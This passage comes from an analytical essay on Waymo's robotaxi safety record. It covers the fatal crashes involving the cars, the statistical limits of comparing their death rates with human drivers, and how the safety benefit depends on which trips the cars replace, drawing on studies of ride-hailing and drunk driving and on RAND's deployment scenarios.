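The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:20 a.m. on September 14, 2025. Waymo's report to the regulator, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the car's speed as 8 mph. The car had its signal on and was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and give way to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the rider and drove off, according to the Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

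The third was in Dallas on August 7, 2026. Police told FOX 4 (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*) that a man was crossing the street outside a crosswalk when a car hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo had slowed. This crash is not in Waymo's latest figures, which stop in June and don't yet include Dallas.

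There could be other fatal crashes that attracted less attention, but Waymo's own data limit how many. Its serious-injury category, which includes fatal crashes, contains only about three crashes through June 2026. The percentages for each city imply two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. Unless a police report is missing, Waymo's cars were in two or three fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles.

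Two deaths over that distance is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 2.7. The national rate is about 1.25, so Waymo's true rate could be less than a tenth of the national one or more than twice as high.

### Why the national rate is the wrong benchmark

The national death rate covers every kind of road. In 2023 the rate per 100 million miles was 0.59 on freeways, 1.60 on all other roads, which include fast rural highways and city streets, and 0.94 on minor local roads. Excluding freeways raises the benchmark for Waymo's cars, while excluding rural highways lowers it. Liu points out that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less.

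*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg article, cites a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley. Raifman divided Waymo's mileage at the time, 127 million, by its two fatal crashes and got one death per 64 million miles, worse than the national average of one per 80 million. But on roads other than freeways, the national rate is one death per 62.5 million miles, so by that benchmark Waymo was about average. By June 2026 Waymo had more than doubled its mileage, apparently without another death, and the same division gives one per 136 million miles. The comparison with the national average reversed within nine months, so it is not much use for judging how safe the cars are.

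Raifman's comparison also has the same flaw as comparing Uber's death rate with the national rate, because it counts every death but only Waymo's miles. Scanlon and colleagues avoid this by counting vehicles in fatal crashes. Their human rates for freeways range from 5 per billion miles in Phoenix to 14 in Atlanta. An automated fleet with a freeway rate of 15 in Phoenix would be close to Atlanta's human rate but about three times Phoenix's. Human rates on surface streets are between 1.2 and 5.3 times the freeway rates, depending on the area.

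The paper also calculates how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For fatal crashes on freeways, a fleet that is 75% safer than human drivers needs 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles, depending on the city, and one that is 25% safer needs 8.4 to 21.4 billion. The distances vary only because human fatal crash rates differ between cities. At a given level of safety, the fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have a fixed number of fatal crashes, which takes more miles where the human rate is lower.

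The table uses the same method for surface streets, with the national figure of 16 deaths per billion miles as a rough human rate. The rate of vehicles in fatal crashes is probably somewhat higher, which would shorten the distances.

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Human fatal crashes over the distance | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 116 | 7.2 billion |
| 50% | 26 | 1.6 billion |
| 75% | 10 | 630 million |
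| 90% | 6 | 380 million |

Koopman, quoted by Zipper, estimates that Waymo needs around 2 billion miles for a clear comparison, which is about right if its cars halve the death rate. Waymo added roughly 15 million miles a month in its four largest markets in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 380 million miles early in 2027 and 630 million in 2028.

A comparison with sober drivers takes longer. Suppose Waymo's cars have 4 fatal crashes per billion miles, 75% below the average of 16. If removing drunk drivers lowers the benchmark by the full 30%, to about 11, the cars' rate is only 65% lower, and the distance needed doubles to about 1.3 billion miles. Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates. That would make a statistical answer for deaths almost impossible, because Waymo would have to run essentially the same software for years.

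### The argument over lives saved

Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, says it is too early to credit the cars with saving lives. He objects that they have driven too few miles and that Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, which are more often missing from official data. Waymo combines them because a count of serious injuries alone could make a technology look safer if it turned injuries into deaths. The missing data probably understate Waymo's advantage. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco study of hospital records in which the police had no report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of severely injured pedestrians.

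Zipper goes further and says we don't know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. That claim was already doubtful for Waymo in January 2026, and six months later the independent IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes. His doubts about deaths are better supported, since Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, told him there was "not yet sufficient mileage" to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

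Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks the evidence is good enough to act on now. In a *New York Times* op-ed in December 2025, he compared Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because withholding such an effective treatment would be unethical. He called the rapid expansion of self-driving cars a "public health imperative". The results have since become stronger. Through December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, about 3 when 38 were expected. Six months later the reduction had reached 95%, apparently without another such crash.

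The comparison with a medical trial is useful but incomplete. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, whereas Waymo chooses where its cars drive. Researchers also decide in advance which outcome would justify stopping the trial. Waymo's results are overwhelming if that outcome is serious injury, but there is still very little data on deaths. Preventing serious injuries is a good reason to expand the service even if the effect on deaths is unknown, but it doesn't establish how many lives the cars would save.

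Schneier on Security also quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence*, a book on automated vehicles, who uses the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. The author argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as self-driving tests have had. But people die in many drug trials. A trial should be judged by whether more of them die with the treatment than without it, which a count of deaths alone can't show.

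### From injuries to deaths

There are too few deaths to measure the effect directly, so the case that self-driving cars save lives depends on assuming that deaths fall roughly in line with injuries. Scanlon and colleagues warn against this assumption, even though they work for Waymo, because fatal crashes are different kinds of crashes from minor ones. The table shows their freeway figures beside Waymo's results on city streets.

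| Type of crash | Share of police-reported freeway crashes | Share of fatal freeway crashes | Waymo's reduction in injury crashes on city streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 45–53% | 9–23% | 48% |
| Sideswipe and similar | 20–35% | 8–21% | 82% |
| Single vehicle | 6–12% | 21–26% | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 1% or less | 9–21% | 93% |

If city streets follow a similar pattern, the shift should help Waymo. Rear-end crashes, where its advantage is smallest, make up a smaller share of deaths, and the types where it does best make up a larger share. This makes sense because people die in crashes caused by drinking and by losing control at high speed, which a computer doesn't do. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, its car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

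The results are less favourable for two other types of crash. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected of human drivers, and 19 secondary crashes (where the car is not part of the first impact), against 30. Neither difference is statistically significant. Head-on crashes are much more common among fatal freeway crashes than among minor ones, and the deaths in San Francisco and Dallas both occurred in secondary crashes.

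Speed also limits what we can infer about deaths. Rarely injuring pedestrians at 25 mph doesn't show that a car can avoid them at 60 mph, when a pedestrian who is hit has a more than 75% chance of serious injury. Waymo has driven few freeway miles, and even tens of millions of freeway miles without hitting a pedestrian would prove little, because human drivers rarely hit pedestrians on freeways either.

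The two deaths before July 2026 allow a rough test of whether the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes also applies to deaths. At 16 deaths per billion miles, ordinary traffic would have had 4.3 over the distance Waymo drove. With a 95% reduction, Waymo's cars should have been involved in about 0.2. The chance of two or more would be only 2%, or 4% if the human rate were 50% higher. With an 85% reduction, the bottom of the range for serious injuries, the chance is 14%. The reduction in deaths is therefore probably smaller than 95%, but two crashes are very little evidence and it could still be large.

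Counting only the deaths that Waymo's cars caused gives Waymo a better result, because there appear to have been none. If the cars caused deaths as often as ordinary traffic, the expected number would be 4.3, and the chance of none would be about 1%. Leaving out drunk driving lowers the expected number to about 3 and raises the chance of none to 5%. Pedestrians and motorcyclists also cause some of those deaths, which raises the chance further. Waymo's record is fairly good evidence that its cars cause fewer deaths than the average driver, but it is not yet good evidence that they cause fewer than a sober driver.

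## What the choice of comparison does to the estimated net effect

Waymo's cars have had 841 fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The service may have prevented more crashes than that, or far fewer. Not all of those miles replaced human driving, since some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between trips. The passengers who would have driven themselves may also be better or worse drivers than average.

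### Calculating the net effect

For each mile an automated vehicle drives, the change in crash involvements is

*a* − *s* × *h*,

where *a* is the automated vehicle's crash rate, *s* is the share of its miles that replace human miles, and *h* is the crash rate of the replaced drivers. A negative result means fewer crashes. The formula assumes that a crash would not have happened if one of the drivers had stayed at home. This isn't always true, since a tailgater who misses one car may hit the next.

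In the invented population used earlier, drivers with 2 crashes per million miles cover 90% of the distance, and drivers with 20 crashes per million miles cover the other 10%. The table shows the effect of a car with 3 crashes per million miles when all its miles replace human-driven miles (*s* = 1).

| Replaced driving | Rate of the replaced drivers | Change per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers only | 2 | 1 more crash |
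| 5.6% risky | 3 | No change |
| 10% risky, as in the whole population | 3.8 | 0.8 fewer |
| 50% risky | 11 | 8 fewer |
| Risky drivers only | 20 | 17 fewer |

The car breaks even when its crash rate equals that of the drivers it replaces. If risky drivers account for a share *q* of the replaced miles, the replaced drivers' rate is 2 + 18*q*, which equals the car's rate of 3 when *q* is 1/18, or 5.6%. Risky drivers cover 10% of all miles, so the car does harm if they are less than about half as willing to switch as careful drivers.

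### How much room Waymo has

Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 leaves a much larger margin. Its cars reduce injury crashes if more than 18% (0.67 ÷ 3.77) of their miles replace average human driving. If the replaced drivers have half the average risk, about the level of the safest 84% of drivers in the 100-Car study, that share must exceed 36%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the thresholds would be 26% and 52%.

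The table applies the formula to all of Waymo's driverless miles so far.

| Share of Waymo's miles that replace human miles | Replaced drivers have average risk | Replaced drivers have half the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 841 fewer | 330 fewer |
| 50% | 330 fewer | 74 fewer |
| 25% | 74 fewer | 54 more |
| 0% | 182 more | 182 more |

The same driving record is therefore compatible with a large benefit, a small one or some harm. Waymo dismisses the possibility of harm by arguing that its service would have to increase overall travel by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This confuses growth in overall travel with the share of Waymo's own miles that are new travel. Under the formula, crashes would increase if that share exceeded about 82%, which could happen with hardly any change in a city's total traffic.

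Suppose people in a city drive 1 billion miles a year and Waymo's cars drive 10 million, of which 9 million are new travel. Waymo's cars would have 6.7 injury crashes, and the 1 million miles of human driving they replace would have had 3.8. Crashes would go up even though total travel rose by only 0.9%. The share of Waymo's miles that are new equals the percentage increase in total travel only if Waymo's cars drive as far as all the city's human drivers used to. It may still be unlikely that 82% of Waymo's miles are new travel, but an 80% increase in all traffic is much less likely.

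Zipper gives an example in which added travel does outweigh better driving. If automated vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers and total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. This calculation assumes that automated vehicles do all the driving. If they matched Waymo's reported rate instead, there would still be 77% fewer injury crashes after the same growth in travel. Added travel is therefore a much bigger problem for a car slightly safer than average than for one several times safer.

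### Empty miles and replaced trips

Koopman told Zipper that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for around half of their mileage in California. If someone takes a Waymo instead of driving, each mile of the ride requires about two automated miles, so *s* is about 0.5. Koopman assumes that ordinary taxis are also empty half the time. If so, a Waymo trip that replaces a taxi trip also removes the taxi's empty miles, and *s* is close to 1.

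The next table uses these shares and Waymo's overall rate. The figure for drunk driving is the sober rate multiplied by 3.93, the relative risk at the .08 limit in the Virginia Beach study.

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | *s* | *h* | Change in injury crashes per million Waymo miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven at the .08 alcohol limit | 0.5 | about 14 | 6.5 fewer |
| Taken a taxi or ride-hail car with an average driver | 1 | 3.77 | 3.1 fewer |
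| Driven at average risk | 0.5 | 3.77 | 1.2 fewer |
| Driven at half the average risk | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.3 fewer |
| Taken transit, walked or stayed at home | 0 | none | 0.7 more |

Replacing one drunk drive offsets the added risk of replacing about ten transit trips of the same length, while replacing a careful person's drive doesn't offset even one. If nobody switched from taxis and all the replaced drivers had half the average risk, at least 71% of Waymo's passenger miles would have to replace driving for the service to avoid a net increase in risk. The estimate is slightly biased against Waymo in one respect, because it ignores the chance that a person who walks instead of riding is hit by a car.

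Waymo publishes where its cars drive, but not how its passengers would otherwise have travelled, so the evidence on *s* is indirect. YipitData, which analyses electronic receipts, followed regular Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compared 268 people who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025 with others who never used it. Uber trips fell by 13.8% among the Waymo users and 13.2% among the others. If Waymo rides had mainly replaced Uber rides, the Waymo users should have cut back much more. Their total ride-hail trips, including Waymo, rose by 11%.

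The 268 Uber users' Waymo rides seem mostly to have replaced something other than Uber, or to have been extra trips, which points to an *s* of 0.5 or less. This evidence is weak, because people may try a new service at a time when they need to travel more. The 268 were also unusually heavy Uber users, with 72% more trips than the comparison group before they started using Waymo, so later customers could behave differently. According to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), more than nine in ten American adults had never taken such a ride by February 2026.

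Private cars are the largest source of trips that Waymo could replace. In a Los Angeles survey reported by LAist, 91% of respondents travelled in private vehicles, while the next most common category, walking, skateboards and kick scooters, was at 30%. The survey shows how people in the area travel, but not how Waymo's passengers would have travelled otherwise. Hall's *Ride-hailing and urban transportation* puts ride-hailing at only 0.4% of all trips by Americans in 2022. Replacing every Uber in the country would therefore barely change the number of people hurt on the roads, even though the formula gives a good result for a robotaxi that replaces one.

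Waymo also cites studies in which shared automated vehicles greatly reduce total travel. A fleet that drives half its miles empty and carries one party at a time can't achieve this by replacing private cars, because it drives two miles for each one it removes. Strangers would have to share rides, or people who gave up their cars would have to travel less. Zipper instead expects comfortable, affordable robotaxis to lead people to take more and longer trips, and thinks privately owned automated cars could make commutes of several hours bearable. Koopman would rather judge countries by road deaths per person than per mile, since a rate per mile doesn't show the harm from extra driving.

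### Whether ride-hailing reduces drunk driving

The benefit would be much larger if robotaxis mainly replaced drunk drivers. Economists have spent years studying whether Uber does this, with conflicting results.

Brazil and Kirk (2020), in *Ridehailing and alcohol-involved traffic fatalities in the United States*, compared traffic deaths in the main counties of the 100 largest metropolitan areas before and after Uber arrived. They adjusted for population, unemployment, total driving and existing trends. Deaths were 1% higher with Uber, but the confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 6% higher. Alcohol-related deaths did not change overall. But in the most densely populated quarter of counties, total deaths were 6% higher and alcohol-related deaths were 9% higher.

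Brazil and Kirk suggest that Uber takes passengers from public transport and adds to traffic, and they cite evidence that it encourages drinking. If so, *s* is low in dense cities, and Uber may cause some of the drunk trips it carries. But they tested more than a dozen county characteristics, so one or two apparent effects could be chance.

Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, argue that Uber's arrival date is a poor measure of how much people use it. Whether Uber had entered a city explained less than 3% of the variation in Uber trips across neighbourhoods and months. They obtained monthly trip data from Uber for census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, and matched these with federal records of fatal crashes. They tested whether deaths fell more in places where Uber use grew faster. Using only arrival dates, they got eight estimates, some positive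 and some negative, none statistically significant. With the trip data, they estimated that ride-hailing reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%. A later version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), estimates a 5.4% reduction in all traffic deaths in areas where the service operates.

Trip counts are a better measure of ride-hailing than arrival dates, so this is the stronger study. It is less clear that the effect comes from replacing drunk drivers. Alcohol is recorded in about 30% of fatal crashes, and a 6.1% reduction in those would lower total deaths by only about 1.8%. The rest of the 4.0% reduction must come from crashes with no recorded alcohol. The police miss some drunk drivers, which could explain part of it. The neighbourhoods where Uber grew fastest may also have been becoming safer for other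 reasons.

The timing of the crashes is also inconclusive. Anderson and Davis expected the largest effect at night, but the proportional reduction was no larger at night than during the day. Crashes between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. account for about 60% of the estimated reduction in alcohol-related crashes, while about 75% of alcohol-related deaths happen in those hours.

Hospital data from Houston give some support to the idea that ride-hailing replaces drunk driving. *Association of Rideshare Use With Alcohol-Associated Motor Vehicle Crash Trauma* reports that crash injuries at the two major trauma centres were less frequent when people used ride-hailing more. Convictions for impaired driving also fell after ride-hailing arrived. These are correlations in a single city, but the link with injuries was stronger among patients under 30, whom one would expect to take an Uber home from a bar.

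Even a modest number of drunk drivers among those replaced can greatly increase the number of deaths prevented. Marginal Revolution cites an estimate by Levitt and Porter that legally drunk drivers pose 13 times the risk of sober ones. If drunk drivers account for 0.7% of the replaced miles, the average risk of the replaced drivers is only 8% above the sober rate. If they account for 10%, it is 2.2 times the sober rate, so each replaced mile prevents about twice as many deaths.

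However, robotaxis may reduce drunk driving less than Uber did, because they operate in cities where Uber already exists. A drinker who switches from Uber to Waymo would not have driven anyway. Waymo also charges more than human ride-hail services in San Francisco, according to Zipper, so it is unlikely to attract people who drive home drunk because an Uber costs too much. Lower late-night fares could change this.

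### Where the cars operate

The benefit per mile also depends on the city. The table is based on Waymo's any-injury rates and mileage through June 2026. It shows how many crashes the service prevents if every mile replaces average local driving, and the smallest share of miles that must do so for the service not to increase crashes overall.

| Area | Share of Waymo's miles | Injury crashes prevented per million miles | Break-even share, average drivers | Break-even share, drivers at half the average risk |
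|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 30% | 6.0 | 10% | 20% |
| Atlanta | 3% | 5.6 | 13% | 25% |
| Austin | 8% | 2.7 | 16% | 32% |
| Los Angeles | 25% | 1.6 | 35% | 69% |
| Phoenix | 34% | 1.4 | 29% | 57% |

Waymo's cars do 59% of their driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where they prevent the fewest crashes per mile. If half of their miles replaced driving by careful people and the other half were driven without passengers, the service would slightly increase injury crashes in both cities. Under the same assumptions, it would still reduce injury crashes in San Francisco by about one per million miles.

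San Francisco's advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. Dense streets have more crashes, but people in dense areas can walk or take a train more easily, so a smaller share of Waymo miles there may replace human driving. Phoenix has fewer crashes per mile and fewer alternatives to the car. We can't tell which city gains more from an extra Waymo without knowing how passengers in each city would otherwise have travelled.

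Drunk drivers on fast roads outside cities cause some of the worst crashes, and replacing one with a self-driving taxi would prevent more deaths per trip than replacing a sober driver downtown. But customers there are far apart, so a taxi would have to drive a long way empty to reach them. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to start where demand is dense, and passengers in those areas also have the most other ways to travel.

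### Whether to deploy cars that are slightly better than average

Whose driving the cars replace matters even more when the cars' safety advantage is small. In *The Enemy of Good*, summarised in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared selling automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

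In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

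The model described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) calculates deaths from the user's assumptions about the pace of adoption, the rate of improvement and the effect on how much people travel, so its results are not forecasts. None of the model's inputs directly represents which drivers switch first.

Whether automated cars reduce or increase crashes in the early years could depend on which drivers switch first. In the invented population, a car 10% better than average has 3.42 crashes per million miles. Replacing human driving with this car leaves the number of crashes unchanged when 7.9% of the replaced miles are risky, only a little below the 10% in the population as a whole. Even if the replaced drivers are exactly average, crashes rise if each mile they give up leads to more than 1.11 automated miles. A robotaxi that is empty half the time would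 have to be at least 50% safer than average to replace private cars without adding crashes. Privately owned automated cars might drive fewer empty miles. These problems would matter less in the later decades of RAND's scenarios, when the cars are far safer and have replaced so much driving that the mix of replaced drivers must be close to average.

There could be few early adopters. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) analysed answers from 1,745 Americans in a nationally representative survey. Only 11% of those asked about a self-driving car would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent believed 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

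Shariff and colleagues treat this overconfidence as an obstacle to a life-saving technology, but they acknowledge that an extremely safe driver would gain no safety from such a car. In the invented population, a driver with a rate of 2 is right to refuse a car with a rate of 3, and refusing prevents crashes. But dangerous drivers who think they are careful will refuse as well, and their refusals will add far more crashes than the safe drivers' refusals prevent.

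RAND also assumes that cars improve faster once many people use them, because their software learns from more miles and more varied conditions. Waymo's history weakens this argument. After only 7.1 million driverless miles, about as far as Americans drive in 70 seconds, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo had also tested with human supervisors and in simulation, and did not need to sell millions of mediocre cars to the public first. Other companies may find it harder to improve without wide deployment.

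Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology. Kalra herself says that a major backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thinks the right time to introduce the cars is probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged another in 2023. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible.

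The rest of the industry carried on, however, and Waymo's driverless mileage more than quadrupled in 2024, the year after the Cruise crash. RAND's two scenarios also give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to save more lives. Assume that early deployment saves 1.1 million lives without a backlash and none after a backlash that ends automated driving for good, and that waiting carries no risk of its own. Early deployment then saves more lives on average than waiting as long as the chance of such a backlash is below 47%. If a backlash only delayed the cars until 2040, the result would be about the same as waiting.

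RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and says that neither he nor those companies influenced the research. Waymo now cites the study as a reason not to wait for perfect cars. But Waymo reports an 82% advantage for its own cars, so its case doesn't depend on the disputed claim about cars that are 10% better. That claim matters more for newer companies, whose cars may be only slightly safer than the average driver when the companies ask to carry passengers.
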